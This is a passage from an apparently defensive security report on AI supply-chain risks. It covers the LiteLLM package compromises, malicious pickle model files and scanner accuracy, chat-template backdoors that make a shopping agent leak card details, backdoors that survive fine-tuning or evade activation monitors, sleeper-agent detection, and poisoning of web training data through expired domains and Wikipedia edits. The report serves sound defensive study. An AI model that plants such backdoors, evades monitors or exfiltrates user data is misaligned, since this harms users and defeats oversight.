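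However, a lock file protects only the software installed from it. FutureSearch's lock file protected its project but not another tool on the same laptop. A lock file also would not have helped a developer who refreshed it during the attack, because it would have recorded the malicious file's hash and the installer would then have accepted only that file. Every application needs updates eventually, so developers still have to decide when a new version is safe to accept.

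### Waiting before an update

A cooldown delays the installation of new releases. The malicious LiteLLM packages were available for 152 minutes in March and 104 in October. Attackers also compromised telnyx, another package on PyPI, during the March campaign, and that release was available for 222 minutes. A 12-hour cooldown would have been long enough to avoid all of these. A three-day cooldown is more than 19 times as long as the longest, which allows for weekends and for malware that is harder to spot.

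The most serious objection to a cooldown is that it also delays security patches. A published patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and they can attack users who have not yet installed the patch. LiteLLM argues that AI agents have made this problem more urgent because they can turn a patch into an attack so quickly. For the most severe flaws, it plans to give organisations the fix through a private registry before publishing anything.

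PyPI recommends combining the cooldown with a vulnerability scanner and making exceptions for security updates. Dependabot and Renovate, two popular tools that propose updates automatically, already do this by default. This is a sensible compromise, but it gives attackers a reason to present a malicious release as an urgent fix, so an organisation that turns off the cooldown whenever a release mentions security gains little protection from it. The exception should apply only to one named version, after somebody outside the project has confirmed the flaw.

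Another objection is that somebody has to install a new release before anyone can discover that it is malicious. If every user waits three days, the discovery might come three days later. The March attack partly supports this objection, because the engineer who raised the alarm was a victim and noticed the malware only because it had a bug.

Security companies can examine every new release without using it themselves. According to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026), several of them identified the October attack on LiteLLM within six minutes of publication. But LiteLLM learned of it only shortly before 13:00, more than an hour later, and the package remained available until 13:23. Better scanning would have saved very little of that time. Users with a cooldown, a set waiting period before installing new releases, were safe throughout the delay, whatever caused it. PyPI also automatically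 quarantines a package when enough trusted reporters flag it. It quarantined telnyx this way, but only almost two hours after the first report.

Attackers can adapt to cooldowns as well. Malware could do nothing for four days, or wait for instructions from outside. One component of the October release waited for instructions by repeatedly checking a file on GitHub for the address of further code to run. The file was empty when researchers looked at it. A scanner can still notice suspicious code that has not yet acted, but it may miss code that resembles an ordinary feature. The backdoor that an attacker put in the compression tool xz in 2024 was public for about five weeks before an engineer found it, so a three-day wait would not have helped. Cooldowns work well against attackers who need to steal many keys quickly, but they offer much less protection from a patient attacker who wants access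 to a few particular organisations.

### What a signature proves

Trusted Publishing replaces the kind of long-lived token that the attackers stole in March. The maintainer tells PyPI which build process may publish the package. When that process runs, the service that hosts it confirms its identity to PyPI. PyPI then issues a token that soon expires, so an attacker who copies it must use it almost immediately.

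After the March attack, FutureSearch wrote that Trusted Publishing would have prevented it, because the attacker would have had to compromise the build process. That is true only if publishing runs separately from everything else. LiteLLM's scanner shared an environment with the publishing step, so a malicious scanner might have used a short-lived token before it expired. In October the attacker did compromise the build process, and Trusted Publishing helped him because his release arrived through the approved route.

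The same problem affects signatures. Dholakia and Jaff said in March that they wanted users to be able to verify that a release came from LiteLLM. The October release did come from LiteLLM's pipeline, and its signature was genuine. A signature shows which pipeline made a file and that nobody has changed the file since, but not that the pipeline was building the right source code or that the people who started it were authorised to.

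After the attack, LiteLLM replaced its signing key on 23 October. It says releases from 15 November onwards use keyless signing, which removes the need for a stored key. Keyless signing protects against someone who steals a key and signs files elsewhere. It would not have stopped the October attacker, who did not need to steal the key because the pipeline signed the file for him.

A provenance attestation contains more information than a plain signature, so it might have revealed the false source. The attacker had named his repository Berri-AI/litellm, while the real one is BerriAI/litellm. Help Net Security reports that the container image's build records gave the false name as the source. Anyone who compared that name with the correct one before running the image would have caught the attack. A computer should make the comparison, since a person could easily overlook the extra hyphen.

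The same check would probably not have caught the problem in the Python package. PyPI's *LiteLLM* page for version 1.83.8, a legitimate release from earlier in the year, lists the publisher as a build script in BerriAI/project-releaser, a repository that publishes the code but does not contain it. The more detailed record on PyPI's *litellm-dev* page, for a related package, lists the file's hash, the build script and the exact version of the releaser, but not the source code that the releaser fetched. If the record for 1.107.0 followed the same pattern, it listed the correct publisher, and a user who checked it would have found nothing wrong.

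The attacker had changed the releaser, and the record does identify the releaser's version. But LiteLLM also changes the releaser for legitimate reasons, and the repository is private, so outsiders cannot tell a legitimate change from a malicious one. The check would be useful only if the package's signed record included the source repository and its exact version. The container's record apparently did include the repository.

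A more thorough method is to compare the published package with the public source code. After March, LiteLLM did this for 20 earlier releases, and all of them matched. In October the official source code for 1.107.0 was clean, and the attacker's only change to the package was to add three files, so even comparing file names could have revealed them. The checker needs to get the real repository's address from their own records, because using the address in the build record would mean comparing the malicious package with the malicious source, and the two would match.

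Comparing a package with its source is harder when the package contains compiled code, which looks nothing like the source. The checker has to rebuild the package and see whether the result is identical. This works only if the project's builds are reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces exactly the same output. An attacker with an owner's token could also put malicious code into the official source, where it would pass the comparison, but the code would then be public and other developers could read it.

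### Approvals and permissions

Two-person approval is meant to stop anyone from publishing a release alone. But the system checks accounts, so an attacker who has stolen two of them can give both approvals. Requiring the office laptop was a better safeguard because a thief on the internet could not simply copy it. However, Jensen and Wang admit that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove this requirement too.

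The rule would be stronger if the registry enforced it, or if changing it also required a second person with a physical key. Even so, the approvals on the releaser stopped the attacker's first attempt and forced him to disable a protection, a rare event that an alarm can detect. LiteLLM learned of the attack only after the release, so either nobody received such a warning or it came too late.

Least privilege would have interrupted both attacks earlier. In March, a scanner that could read the source code but not the publishing credentials would have had no token to steal. In October, the agent platform could have used a separate account that could only propose changes to certain repositories. The attacker would still have got into the platform, but he could not have used what he found there to switch off the releaser's protections. This control would probably have stopped the October attack,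 but not certainly, because he might have looked for another way in.

Users can apply the same principle to the gateway. It must hold the keys to model providers, but it rarely needs an engineer's personal credentials or access to the rest of the company's cloud. Users can also limit its outgoing connections. The malware sent stolen data to addresses that resembled LiteLLM's own, which a gateway restricted to its model providers could not have reached. Spending limits on the keys would reduce the damage if the keys leaked in some other way. None of these measures depends on recognising the malicious release, so they would also help against a backdoor that nobody has noticed.

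### When nobody has tampered with anything

Controls that verify a file's origin protect users only if the maintainers' own version is safe. In November 2025 the security firm Oligo described a flaw, called ShadowMQ, in the maintainers' own versions of several programs that run language models and answer requests to them. Parts of these programs exchanged messages and unpacked them with pickle, a Python format that can execute code as it is unpacked. Anyone who could send a message to the affected part could therefore take control of the server.

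Oligo first found the flaw in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024. It later found the same pattern in other widely used programs, including vLLM, SGLang and Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM. The flaw had spread because developers copied code from one project to another, which is normal in open-source software and usually saves work. SGLang's developers noted in a code comment that they had adapted the file from vLLM.

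A lock file would have delivered exactly the vulnerable code that the developers intended to publish, and a truthful attestation would have confirmed where it came from. A cooldown would only have delayed the fix. An inventory of packages would not have shown that the projects shared the code, because copied code does not appear as a dependency. When one project fixes the flaw, the others get no automatic update, and their developers may not know they need one. A company that ran both vLLM and SGLang to avoid relying on a single program could have had the same flaw in both.

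Different defences work here. Whoever finds such a flaw should search other projects for the same code and warn their maintainers, as Oligo did. Operators can protect themselves even before a patch exists by blocking outside access to the channels a program uses only for internal messages. Developers can replace pickle with a format that carries only data, so that unpacking an attacker's message cannot by itself run code, though the message may still contain false information.

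## Adopting a pretrained model from a public source

Many developers also use pickle, the format behind the ShadowMQ flaw, to distribute trained models. A downloaded model file may run an attacker's code on the computer that opens it, or its weights may contain a backdoor that changes the model's answers when someone supplies the trigger. A safer file format prevents most attacks of the first kind but does not remove a backdoor, because the backdoor is part of the weights that the user wants.

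### Files that run code when they are opened

A model is mostly large arrays of numbers. Python's pickle format stores them as a short program that rebuilds the model. Most steps in the program create a list or fill in values, but a step can also import almost any function on the computer and call it. If an attacker adds a step that runs a system command, Python executes it while opening the file, before anyone uses the model.

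The Safetensors file format, which Hugging Face released in 2022, holds only the arrays and a block of descriptive text. It has no instruction for calling a function, so reading a Safetensors file cannot by itself start a program.

Pickle is still common. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found pickle models in 44.9% of the Hugging Face repositories that had at least 1,000 downloads a month in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The figures suggest that new projects mostly choose other formats, but not that pickle use fell by four fifths in a year, because the first figure includes all the older repositories.

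Older pickle files tend to stay in their repositories. Kellas and colleagues counted 1.7 billion downloads a month from repositories that offered both pickle and safetensors. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) found that developers were not accepting the conversions proposed by Hugging Face's automatic tool. It advises anyone who does convert a model to delete the pickle file, because users may otherwise load it by accident.

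Since version 2.6, PyTorch has by default opened pickle files with a restricted loader, which permits only a short list of functions. Some harmless models need functions that aren't on the list. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that held only pickle models, and 15.4% of them contained at least one model that the loader would reject. Some libraries therefore turn off the restricted loader for their users, who may never learn that they have lost the protection. Kellas and colleagues built a tool called PickleBall, which uses each library's source code to create a separate list of permitted functions for that library. In their test, it blocked all 84 malicious models but loaded only 79.8% of the 252 harmless ones.

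### How many uploads are malicious, and how well scanners find them

Published counts of malicious models vary widely. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) cites one search that found 91 among about 760,000 models on Hugging Face and another that found 14 among 12,793. The second rate is about nine times the first, perhaps because the two teams scanned different kinds of model. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models by April 2025, but these are warnings that nobody has confirmed as attacks.

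Warnings are a poor guide because harmless models and attacks often use the same functions. Hugging Face labelled 21 of the recent files that Qin and colleagues collected "unsafe", but the researchers inspected all 21 by hand and judged them harmless. Most were versions of a popular image detector whose files use a suspicious-looking function to rebuild the model.

Qin and colleagues then tested three open-source scanners and their own tool, Ditto, on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models. Pradhan and colleagues tested the same three scanners on 3,000 models they built to evade detection.

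| Scanner | Harmless models flagged | Malicious models missed | Evasive models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 28.7% | 0% | 0 of 3,000 |
| ModelScan | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0 of 3,000 |
| Fickling | 99.5% | 1.2% | 3,000 of 3,000 |
| Ditto | 0.7% | 0% | not tested |

PickleScan found every known attack that it managed to scan but none of the new ones. Fickling's perfect score in the last column means little, because it flags nearly everything. The evasive models worked only if the victim also followed the attacker's instructions to install or download something else. PyTorch's restricted loader stopped 2,039 of these models but let through 961 of the 1,000 that used the most effective method.

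Ditto follows what each suspicious function would do and asks a language model whether that looks like an attack. Its results depend heavily on the language model. When Qin and colleagues substituted GPT-4.1-nano, Ditto missed 24 of the 92 malicious models. An attacker can also write text into the file to persuade the language model that the file is safe. Qin and colleagues made only a preliminary test of this.

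Malicious models are so rare that even a scanner that catches all of them can be hard to use, because most of its alarms may be false. At the higher of the two rates above, 14 in 12,793, about 11 of every 10,000 models would be malicious. With PickleScan's false-alarm rate, the scanner would flag those 11 and about 2,870 harmless models, so only one alarm in 260 would be real. With Ditto's rate, there would be about 70 false alarms, and one alarm in seven would be real. A security team could investigate 81 flagged files, but it would probably start to ignore a tool that flagged 2,900.

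The percentages in the table also leave out files that a scanner could not finish. ModelScan failed on about a fifth of Qin and colleagues' models. *Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026) reports a worse case with artificial test files. ModelScan was right every time it gave a verdict, but it gave one for only 67 of 135 groups of files and gave none for 48 of the 70 malicious groups. A company that accepted every file that raised no alarm would have accepted all 48. ModelAudit, added as a second scanner, caught all 70 malicious groups but also flagged 60 of the 65 harmless ones.

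Attackers have used this gap. ReversingLabs, a security company, found malicious models on Hugging Face with broken pickle files that PickleScan could not examine properly. Python executes a pickle's steps in order, so code near the start runs even if the file fails later. The safe rule is to refuse any file that the scanner cannot finish scanning.

### Danger in the files around the weights

A safe file format protects only the files that use it. In January 2026 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described flaws in three libraries: Nvidia's NeMo, Salesforce's Uni2TS, and FlexTok, from Apple and a Swiss university. Uni2TS and FlexTok work only with safetensors files. But a model also needs settings that specify which components to build, and all three libraries passed these settings to a tool called Hydra. Hydra was meant to receive the name of a component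 and some values for it, but it accepted the name of any Python function, so whoever wrote the settings could make it run code of their choice.

All three libraries now have fixes, and Unit 42 had found no attacks by December 2025. Hydra's developers added a list of forbidden names, but an attacker can get around it by calling the same function under another name. NeMo's fix instead looks up what a name refers to and accepts it only if it belongs to an approved library. Unit 42 counted over a hundred Python libraries that models on Hugging Face use, and almost 50 of them use Hydra in some way.

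Some attackers put malicious code in a repository's scripts rather than in its model files. In May 2026 a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter imitated a genuine OpenAI release and copied its description almost word for word. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), its loading script fetched password-stealing software onto Windows machines. The repository reached Hugging Face's list of trending models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, a figure the researchers thought was "almost certainly artificially inflated". Popularity is weak evidence that a model is safe, because attackers can inflate it.

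An attacker can also take over a name that people already trust. Software usually fetches a model by the names of its author and the model. If the author deletes the account, somebody else can register it and upload a different model under the old name. Unit 42 did this with abandoned names that Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry still offered to customers, and gained control of the machines that ran the models. This is hardest to notice when an author has moved a model to a new account, because Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name and software keeps working until an attacker registers that name and the redirection stops. Google now checks daily for models whose authors' accounts no longer exist, but Unit 42 also found thousands of open-source projects that refer to names anyone could claim.

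A developer can solve this problem by pinning the download to a particular commit, a recorded state of the repository identified by a hash. An impostor's repository would not contain that commit, so the download would fail.

Chat templates fall between the two dangers, because a template is a program but the harm appears in the model's answers. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, worked with GGUF, a popular format that stores the weights, tokenizer and template in one file. They altered the templates of 18 models without changing the weights. If a user's message contained a particular ordinary phrase, the template added a hidden instruction to give plausible but wrong answers. Each model answered 500 factual questions under each condition. Average accuracy fell from 90% to 15% when the phrase was present and hardly changed when it was absent.

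In another test, a shopping agent sent the customer's card details to the attacker's server in all four trials with the trigger, then completed the purchase normally. The altered files passed Hugging Face's automatic scans. Filters that examine the user's message did not help, because the template adds its instruction after they run, among the instructions that the model gives the highest priority.

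A reviewer can read this backdoor, unlike one in the weights. Fogel and colleagues found only 3,130 different templates among more than 1.8 million GGUF files, so a registry could review each one and hold back new ones until someone has checked them. A company can instead use the original developer's template. A template that differs from the original is not proof of an attack, because people who convert models sometimes correct mistakes in templates.

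### How a backdoor survives fine-tuning

Somebody who fine-tunes a downloaded model might expect the new training to overwrite anything harmful in it. It often doesn't, for a reason that a single layer of a network can show. Suppose the layer multiplies each of its inputs *x*₁, *x*₂, … by a weight *w*₁, *w*₂, … and adds up the results. In each training step, the change in a weight is

Δ*wᵢ* = −η × *e* × *xᵢ*

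where *e* measures the error on the current example and η is the size of the step. The attacker has trained the model so that one input, *xₜ*, is active only when the trigger is present. The user's examples do not contain the trigger, so *xₜ* is zero every time and *wₜ* stays exactly as the attacker left it.

In large networks, the trigger's signal passes through weights that ordinary text also uses. Fine-tuning changes those weights, so a carelessly made backdoor may fade. An attacker can prepare for this by choosing a very rare trigger and simulating the user's fine-tuning in advance.

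Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave an early demonstration in *BadNets* that a backdoor can survive retraining. They planted one in a network that recognised American traffic signs, then retrained the network on Swedish signs. The trigger still reduced its accuracy by 25% on average. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) extended the attack to language models in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*. When planting the backdoor, they penalised changes that would conflict with the user's later training. In one test, rare nonsense words made the fine-tuned model classify nearly all negative film reviews as positive.

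An encoder can spread a backdoor even more widely. An encoder turns an image or a text into a list of numbers that describes it, and many companies leave a public encoder unchanged and train only a small classifier on top. In *BadEncoder* (2022), Jia, Liu and Gong trained an image encoder *f* so that any image *x* with the trigger *t* gets almost the same description as a reference image *r*, such as a picture of a truck:

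*f*(*x* + *t*) ≈ *f*(*r*), and therefore *g*(*f*(*x* + *t*)) ≈ *g*(*f*(*r*))

for any reasonably smooth classifier *g*. The attacker never needs to see *g*. If it recognises trucks, it will call every image with the trigger a truck, whoever trained it and on whatever data. A fault in the classifier's training data could not explain the error, so a company that looked for one there would find nothing.

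More recently, *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) tested the language models Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 through repeated rounds of fine-tuning. Its attack adjusts the backdoor so that learning ordinary tasks pulls the weights in the same direction, and it reports that over 99% of the effect persisted. The attack was designed to last, and its designers ran the tests themselves. Persistence matters because derived models are used to make further models. A backdoor with a 90% chance of surviving each round of fine-tuning would still reach the fifth generation 59% of the time.

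Some attacks take effect only when users prepare the model for their own use. In *Finetuning-Activated Backdoors in LLMs* (2025), Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues built models that behave normally until somebody fine-tunes them on harmless data, and then insert advertising or refuse requests. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), Egashira, Staab and colleagues triggered the attack with quantization, which rounds a model's weights so that the model fits on a smaller computer. Their models seemed sound at full precision, but rounding them to common GGUF formats raised the rate of insecure code by 88.7 percentage points. A company therefore has to test the exact version it will run, after all fine-tuning and rounding.

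### Looking for a trigger that nobody has named

A good benchmark score is very weak evidence that a model has no backdoor, because an attacker trains a backdoored model to do well on inputs without the trigger. If a model makes no harmful mistakes on 10,000 test questions, a tester can be 95% confident that it will make them on fewer than 3 in 10,000 future questions from the same source. That estimate doesn't cover the attacker's questions, because they don't come from that source.

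Trying every possible trigger is also impractical. A vocabulary of 50,000 words has 2.5 billion ordered pairs, which would take 289 days to test at 100 per second. Adding a third word would multiply the time by 50,000. Researchers have instead tried three ways to detect a backdoor from the traces it leaves.

Trigger reconstruction works backwards from a model's output to the trigger. For each label an image classifier can give, *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) finds the smallest change that would make the classifier give that label to every image. If one label needs a far smaller change than the others, the change is probably a trigger. Language models have no short list of labels to try, so the scanner in Microsoft's *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) starts from training data the model has memorised. Models tend to memorise the examples that planted their backdoor, so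 the scanner first prompts the model to repeat fragments of its training data. It then tests which fragments produce the unusual attention patterns and outputs that a trigger causes. It recovered working triggers from a range of models without knowing the trigger or the harmful behaviour in advance. Microsoft says it works best on backdoors with a fixed output. It also needs the model's files, so customers of a hosted service can't use it.

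The second approach examines activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes an input. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic trained a simple detector on the activations of models that wrote insecure code when a trigger appeared. The detector separated harmful from normal behaviour almost perfectly. But Anthropic had planted these backdoors itself, and the signal might be weaker in backdoors that arose differently. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker can train a backdoor so that its activations look normal.

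The third compares the model with a clean relative, usually the base model. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) subtracted the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and found that the main directions of change corresponded to newly learned behaviour. Monitoring activity along these directions stopped up to 100% of attacks on backdoored models, with a false-alarm rate below 1.2%. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that comparing a fine-tuned model's activations with the base model's, even on random text, can reveal what the model was fine-tuned on. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data largely removed these traces, and an attacker could do the same.

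Comparison is probably the most useful of the three for a company that downloads a modified copy of a well-known model, because the company doesn't have to guess the trigger. It cannot find a backdoor that was already in the base model, since subtracting the base model from the copy removes whatever they share.

### A proof that some backdoors cannot be found

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* whether a good enough backdoor detector could exist. In their setting, a customer has a dishonest contractor train a model and then inspects it.

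The first construction uses a digital signature, which is normally used to prove who issued a file. The contractor adds a hidden check to the model. If an input contains a valid signature made with the contractor's secret key, the model gives the answer the contractor wants. Otherwise, it gives the same answer as it would without the check. To find an input that reveals the backdoor, the customer would have to forge a signature. Nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable time, so no practical amount of testing the model's answers would expose the backdoor. Even someone who sees one input that triggers it cannot make another.

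A customer who can read the weights might notice the hidden check. The second construction deals with this case, but only for a simple kind of model called random Fourier features, which draws many of its weights at random before training. The contractor draws them from a subtly different distribution. To tell the two distributions apart, even a customer with the full model and the training data would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. A similar result holds for a network with one hidden layer of random weights.

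If the theorem's cryptographic assumptions hold, no method can detect every possible backdoor. The theorem doesn't show that the backdoors people actually plant are hard to find, and it gives no white-box construction for a modern language model trained in the usual way. It also doesn't rule out disabling a backdoor without detecting it. For example, adding a little noise to each input would destroy many hidden signatures, although a contractor who expected this could use a coarser signal. A clean scan can never guarantee a buyer that a model has no backdoor, so it matters who trained the model.

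### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

A model can inherit traits from its training text as well as from pretrained weights. Developers often train a model on text that another model wrote, after filtering it, but Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that filtering may not be enough. They instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then removed anything that was not a plain list of numbers and fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the second copy chose owls more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before fine-tuning.

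In a more worrying version, the teacher model had become generally malicious after training on insecure code. The researchers also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the student still gave harmful answers to about 10% of neutral questions, compared with less than 1% for students of normal models.

The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. One exception was GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which apparently began from the same initial weights. This pattern fits a result that Cloud and colleagues prove. If two networks start from the same weights, one small enough training step on the teacher's outputs, whatever their subject, cannot move the student away from the teacher. Training on the numbers pulls the student's weights towards the teacher's, but the numbers contain no information about owls that another kind of model could learn.

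The effect may also be easy to disrupt. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025) found that paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it. Still, a company that fine-tunes a model on generated text should record which model wrote the text, and be most careful when the two models have the same base.

### An acceptance procedure

The shop from the earlier threat model wants to fine-tune a base model for its customer assistant. It could proceed as follows:

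1. Choose the source. The shop should download from the original developer's account, reached through a link on the developer's own website, and look at who trained the parent models. This avoids imitations and altered copies. It does not help if the developer is dishonest or has been deceived, for instance by text that someone planted on the web pages used for training.
2. Check a hash or signature. The shop pins one commit, compares the files with hashes that the developer published, and keeps a private copy. The hashes should come from somewhere other than the registry if possible, since an intruder there might change both, and Hugging Face suffered a break-in in July 2026. The Open Source Security Foundation released a stable tool for signing models in April 2025. It signs a list of hashes for every file in the model's folder, so it can cover the template and settings too. A backdoored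 model can have a perfectly valid signature, however.
3. Insist on a safe format. The shop accepts safetensors, rejects loading scripts, and takes the chat template from the original developer. If only a pickle file exists, it uses PyTorch's restricted loader and rejects the file if a scanner cannot finish. Flaws like those in NeMo and Uni2TS remain possible, because the library that reads the settings may treat them as code.
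4. Load the model in isolation. The first loading, and any conversion from pickle, should take place on a temporary machine without passwords, access to other systems or an internet connection. The shop then keeps only the converted weights. Malware that waits for a particular date or machine may do nothing during this stage, which is why the shop should not keep the original file for later use.
5. Test the behaviour. The shop tests the final version, after fine-tuning and quantization, and compares it with the base model on the same questions. It can also run a trigger scanner. These tests may find a crude backdoor, but they will probably miss one whose designer knew about them.

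The shop should therefore assume that the model has a backdoor when deciding what the assistant may do. A login check in ordinary software protects other customers' orders even if the model does have one. But the check doesn't help when the model's answer is itself the product, such as a medical summary or a piece of code, so somebody has to check those answers.

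## Collecting training data from the public web

Pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training, uses far more web pages than anyone could read, so an honest developer can train on planted text without knowing it. Every company that adopts the model is then exposed to the effects. The attacker's text must first get through every step between the web page and the training run.

### From a web page to a training run

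Suppose somebody posts a false claim as a comment under a blog article. A model learns from it only if it passes through these stages, whose order varies between developers:

1. Crawling. A crawler, a program that follows links and saves pages, has to visit the page after the comment appears. Common Crawl saves the page as the server sends it, without running the scripts that a browser would run.
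2. Text extraction. A program strips out menus and formatting and keeps what looks like the main text. It may drop the comments.
3. Filtering. Simple rules reject pages that are too short, too repetitive or too full of symbols. Other filters check the language and score the quality. They usually judge the whole page, so the comment passes or fails together with the article above it.
4. Deduplication. Another program removes copies and near-copies of the same document.
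5. Training. The developer cuts the remaining text into tokens (words or pieces of words), mixes it with other sources and trains the model on it.

Some attacks fail because the attacker's text is never collected. Online advertisements let anyone pay to put words on other people's websites, but Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl's pages. This is because scripts fetch the advertisement only when a browser displays the page.

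### Buying an address that a dataset already lists

Some datasets are only lists. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 400 million web addresses of pictures, with a caption for each. Everyone who uses it has to download the pictures again. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that an attacker can change the pictures these later users receive. They call this split-view poisoning, because the user gets a different picture from the one the publisher saw at the same address.

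The attack is cheap because domain names expire. When an owner stops paying for one, anybody can register it and serve new pictures from the old addresses. At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of the pictures in LAION-400M (about 41,000), or 0.01% of those in COYO-700M, a similar dataset. Old lists contain more expired domains, but new ones have them too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release $1,000 would already have bought control of 0.1% of its pictures.

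The attacker cannot edit the captions, so he looks for web addresses whose captions already suit the attack. Carlini and colleagues tested this on a private copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained an image model on the result. The attack made the model give a chosen picture the wrong label 60% of the time. Another version made a safety filter classify a chosen picture as indecent more than 90% of the time.

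To find out whether people still downloaded these lists, the researchers bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and recorded the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also looked for signs of real attacks in two of the datasets and found none.

The researchers proposed publishing a cryptographic hash of every picture, so that the download program can discard any picture that has changed. An attacker can't get a substitute picture past this check, because nobody knows how to produce a second file with the same SHA-256 hash. Six datasets, including LAION-400M, now publish such hashes. The researchers also added the check as an option to img2dataset, the program behind about three quarters of the requests they received. But three datasets published after the first version of the paper had no hashes, and most download programs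 for two older face datasets didn't check the hashes those datasets provided.

Checking hashes also rejects many harmless pictures, because websites often resize or recompress their images. Of the 3.3 million pictures in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have discarded 62% of the pictures still online. A perceptual hash tolerates small changes and would keep more of these pictures, but an attacker can adjust a poisoned picture until its perceptual hash matches. Neither kind of hash helps if the picture was already malicious when the publisher first saw it.

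### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Wikipedia's volunteers undo about half of the edits they reject within five minutes, but a malicious edit can still reach training data because developers train on periodic snapshots of the site. An edit made just before a snapshot stays in that snapshot even if a volunteer removes it from the live site a minute later. Carlini and colleagues call an edit timed this way frontrunning.

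When they studied it, English Wikipedia began a snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month. The process took nearly a day and copied articles in order of their ID numbers, at a steady pace. An attacker could therefore estimate when it would reach a given article:

copy time ≈ start of this snapshot + (article's copy time in the last snapshot − start of the last snapshot)

Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, publishes the start times of its snapshots, and the public edit history shows roughly when the previous snapshot reached each article. An attacker can use these to predict when the next snapshot will reach an article, and the predictions were mostly within 30 minutes. About 32% of rejected edits stayed up for more than an hour, so a well-timed edit had a fair chance of being included in the snapshot. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English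 articles in this way. For 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. The researchers did not edit any articles, and they point out that account blocks and limits on the number of edits would keep a real attacker well below these figures. But English Wikipedia has millions of articles, so an attacker who poisoned far less than 6.5% of them could still place hundreds of documents.

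Carlini and colleagues proposed that Wikimedia copy articles in random order over 24 hours. Volunteers take 2.5 hours on average to undo a bad edit, so one made at a random time would have about a 10% chance of being copied (2.5/24). Alternatively, Wikimedia could hold each snapshot for a day and then apply the corrections that trusted editors had made in the meantime. About 90% of corrections arrive within a day, so about a tenth of the bad edits would remain. Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues do not report that Wikimedia changed its procedure.

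Holding the snapshot is probably the better choice, because it removes every edit that volunteers catch in time, while a random order only makes the attacker's timing less reliable. Both defences depend on somebody noticing the edit, so an informed attacker would choose an article that few people watch or write a falsehood that looks like an ordinary contribution.

### How many planted comments survive

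Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training dataset from the Allen Institute for AI. Graf and colleagues therefore asked whether an attacker could reach the rest of the web through comment sections. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies the chances of passing each stage:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(extraction keeps the comment) × P(page passes the filters)

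= 3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5% ≈ 0.13%

(Their introduction gives 0.15%.) To obtain these numbers, they searched 181,857 pages from Common Crawl for comment sections. They then took saved copies of the pages that had them, replaced the comments with planted text of about 37 words, and ran the copies through the tools used to build Dolma 3. They posted nothing on real websites.

The filters removed most of the pages, but the poison had little to do with it. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for the poisoned ones. Having GPT-4.1 repeatedly rewrite the comments to get past the filters did not significantly improve survival. Whether a comment survives depends mainly on the page around it, so an attacker gains more by posting on many pages than by refining the wording.

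Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share, but the comparison is easy to misread. The 0.13% is the chance of success for each page the attacker tries, so he would have to try every page in the crawl to poison that share of it. To place 250 comments, he would need to try about 190,000 random pages. If he tried only pages with comment sections, he would need about 6,300:

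250 / (0.719 × 0.055) ≈ 6,300

However, only about 23% of the pages with comments accepted posts from people without an account. If the attacker could use only those pages, the chance per page would fall to about 0.03%, less than half of Wikipedia's share. Moderators and spam filters would reduce that chance further.

Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose. Graf and colleagues tested this on pages that had passed the filters. Random characters meant to teach a model to write gibberish survived in 1.2% of the documents, and a rare trigger string survived in 6.7%. But plain claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%. Rewriting therefore removes most strange-looking poison, but an attacker can get around it by writing normal sentences.

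### Tools that feed bad text to crawlers

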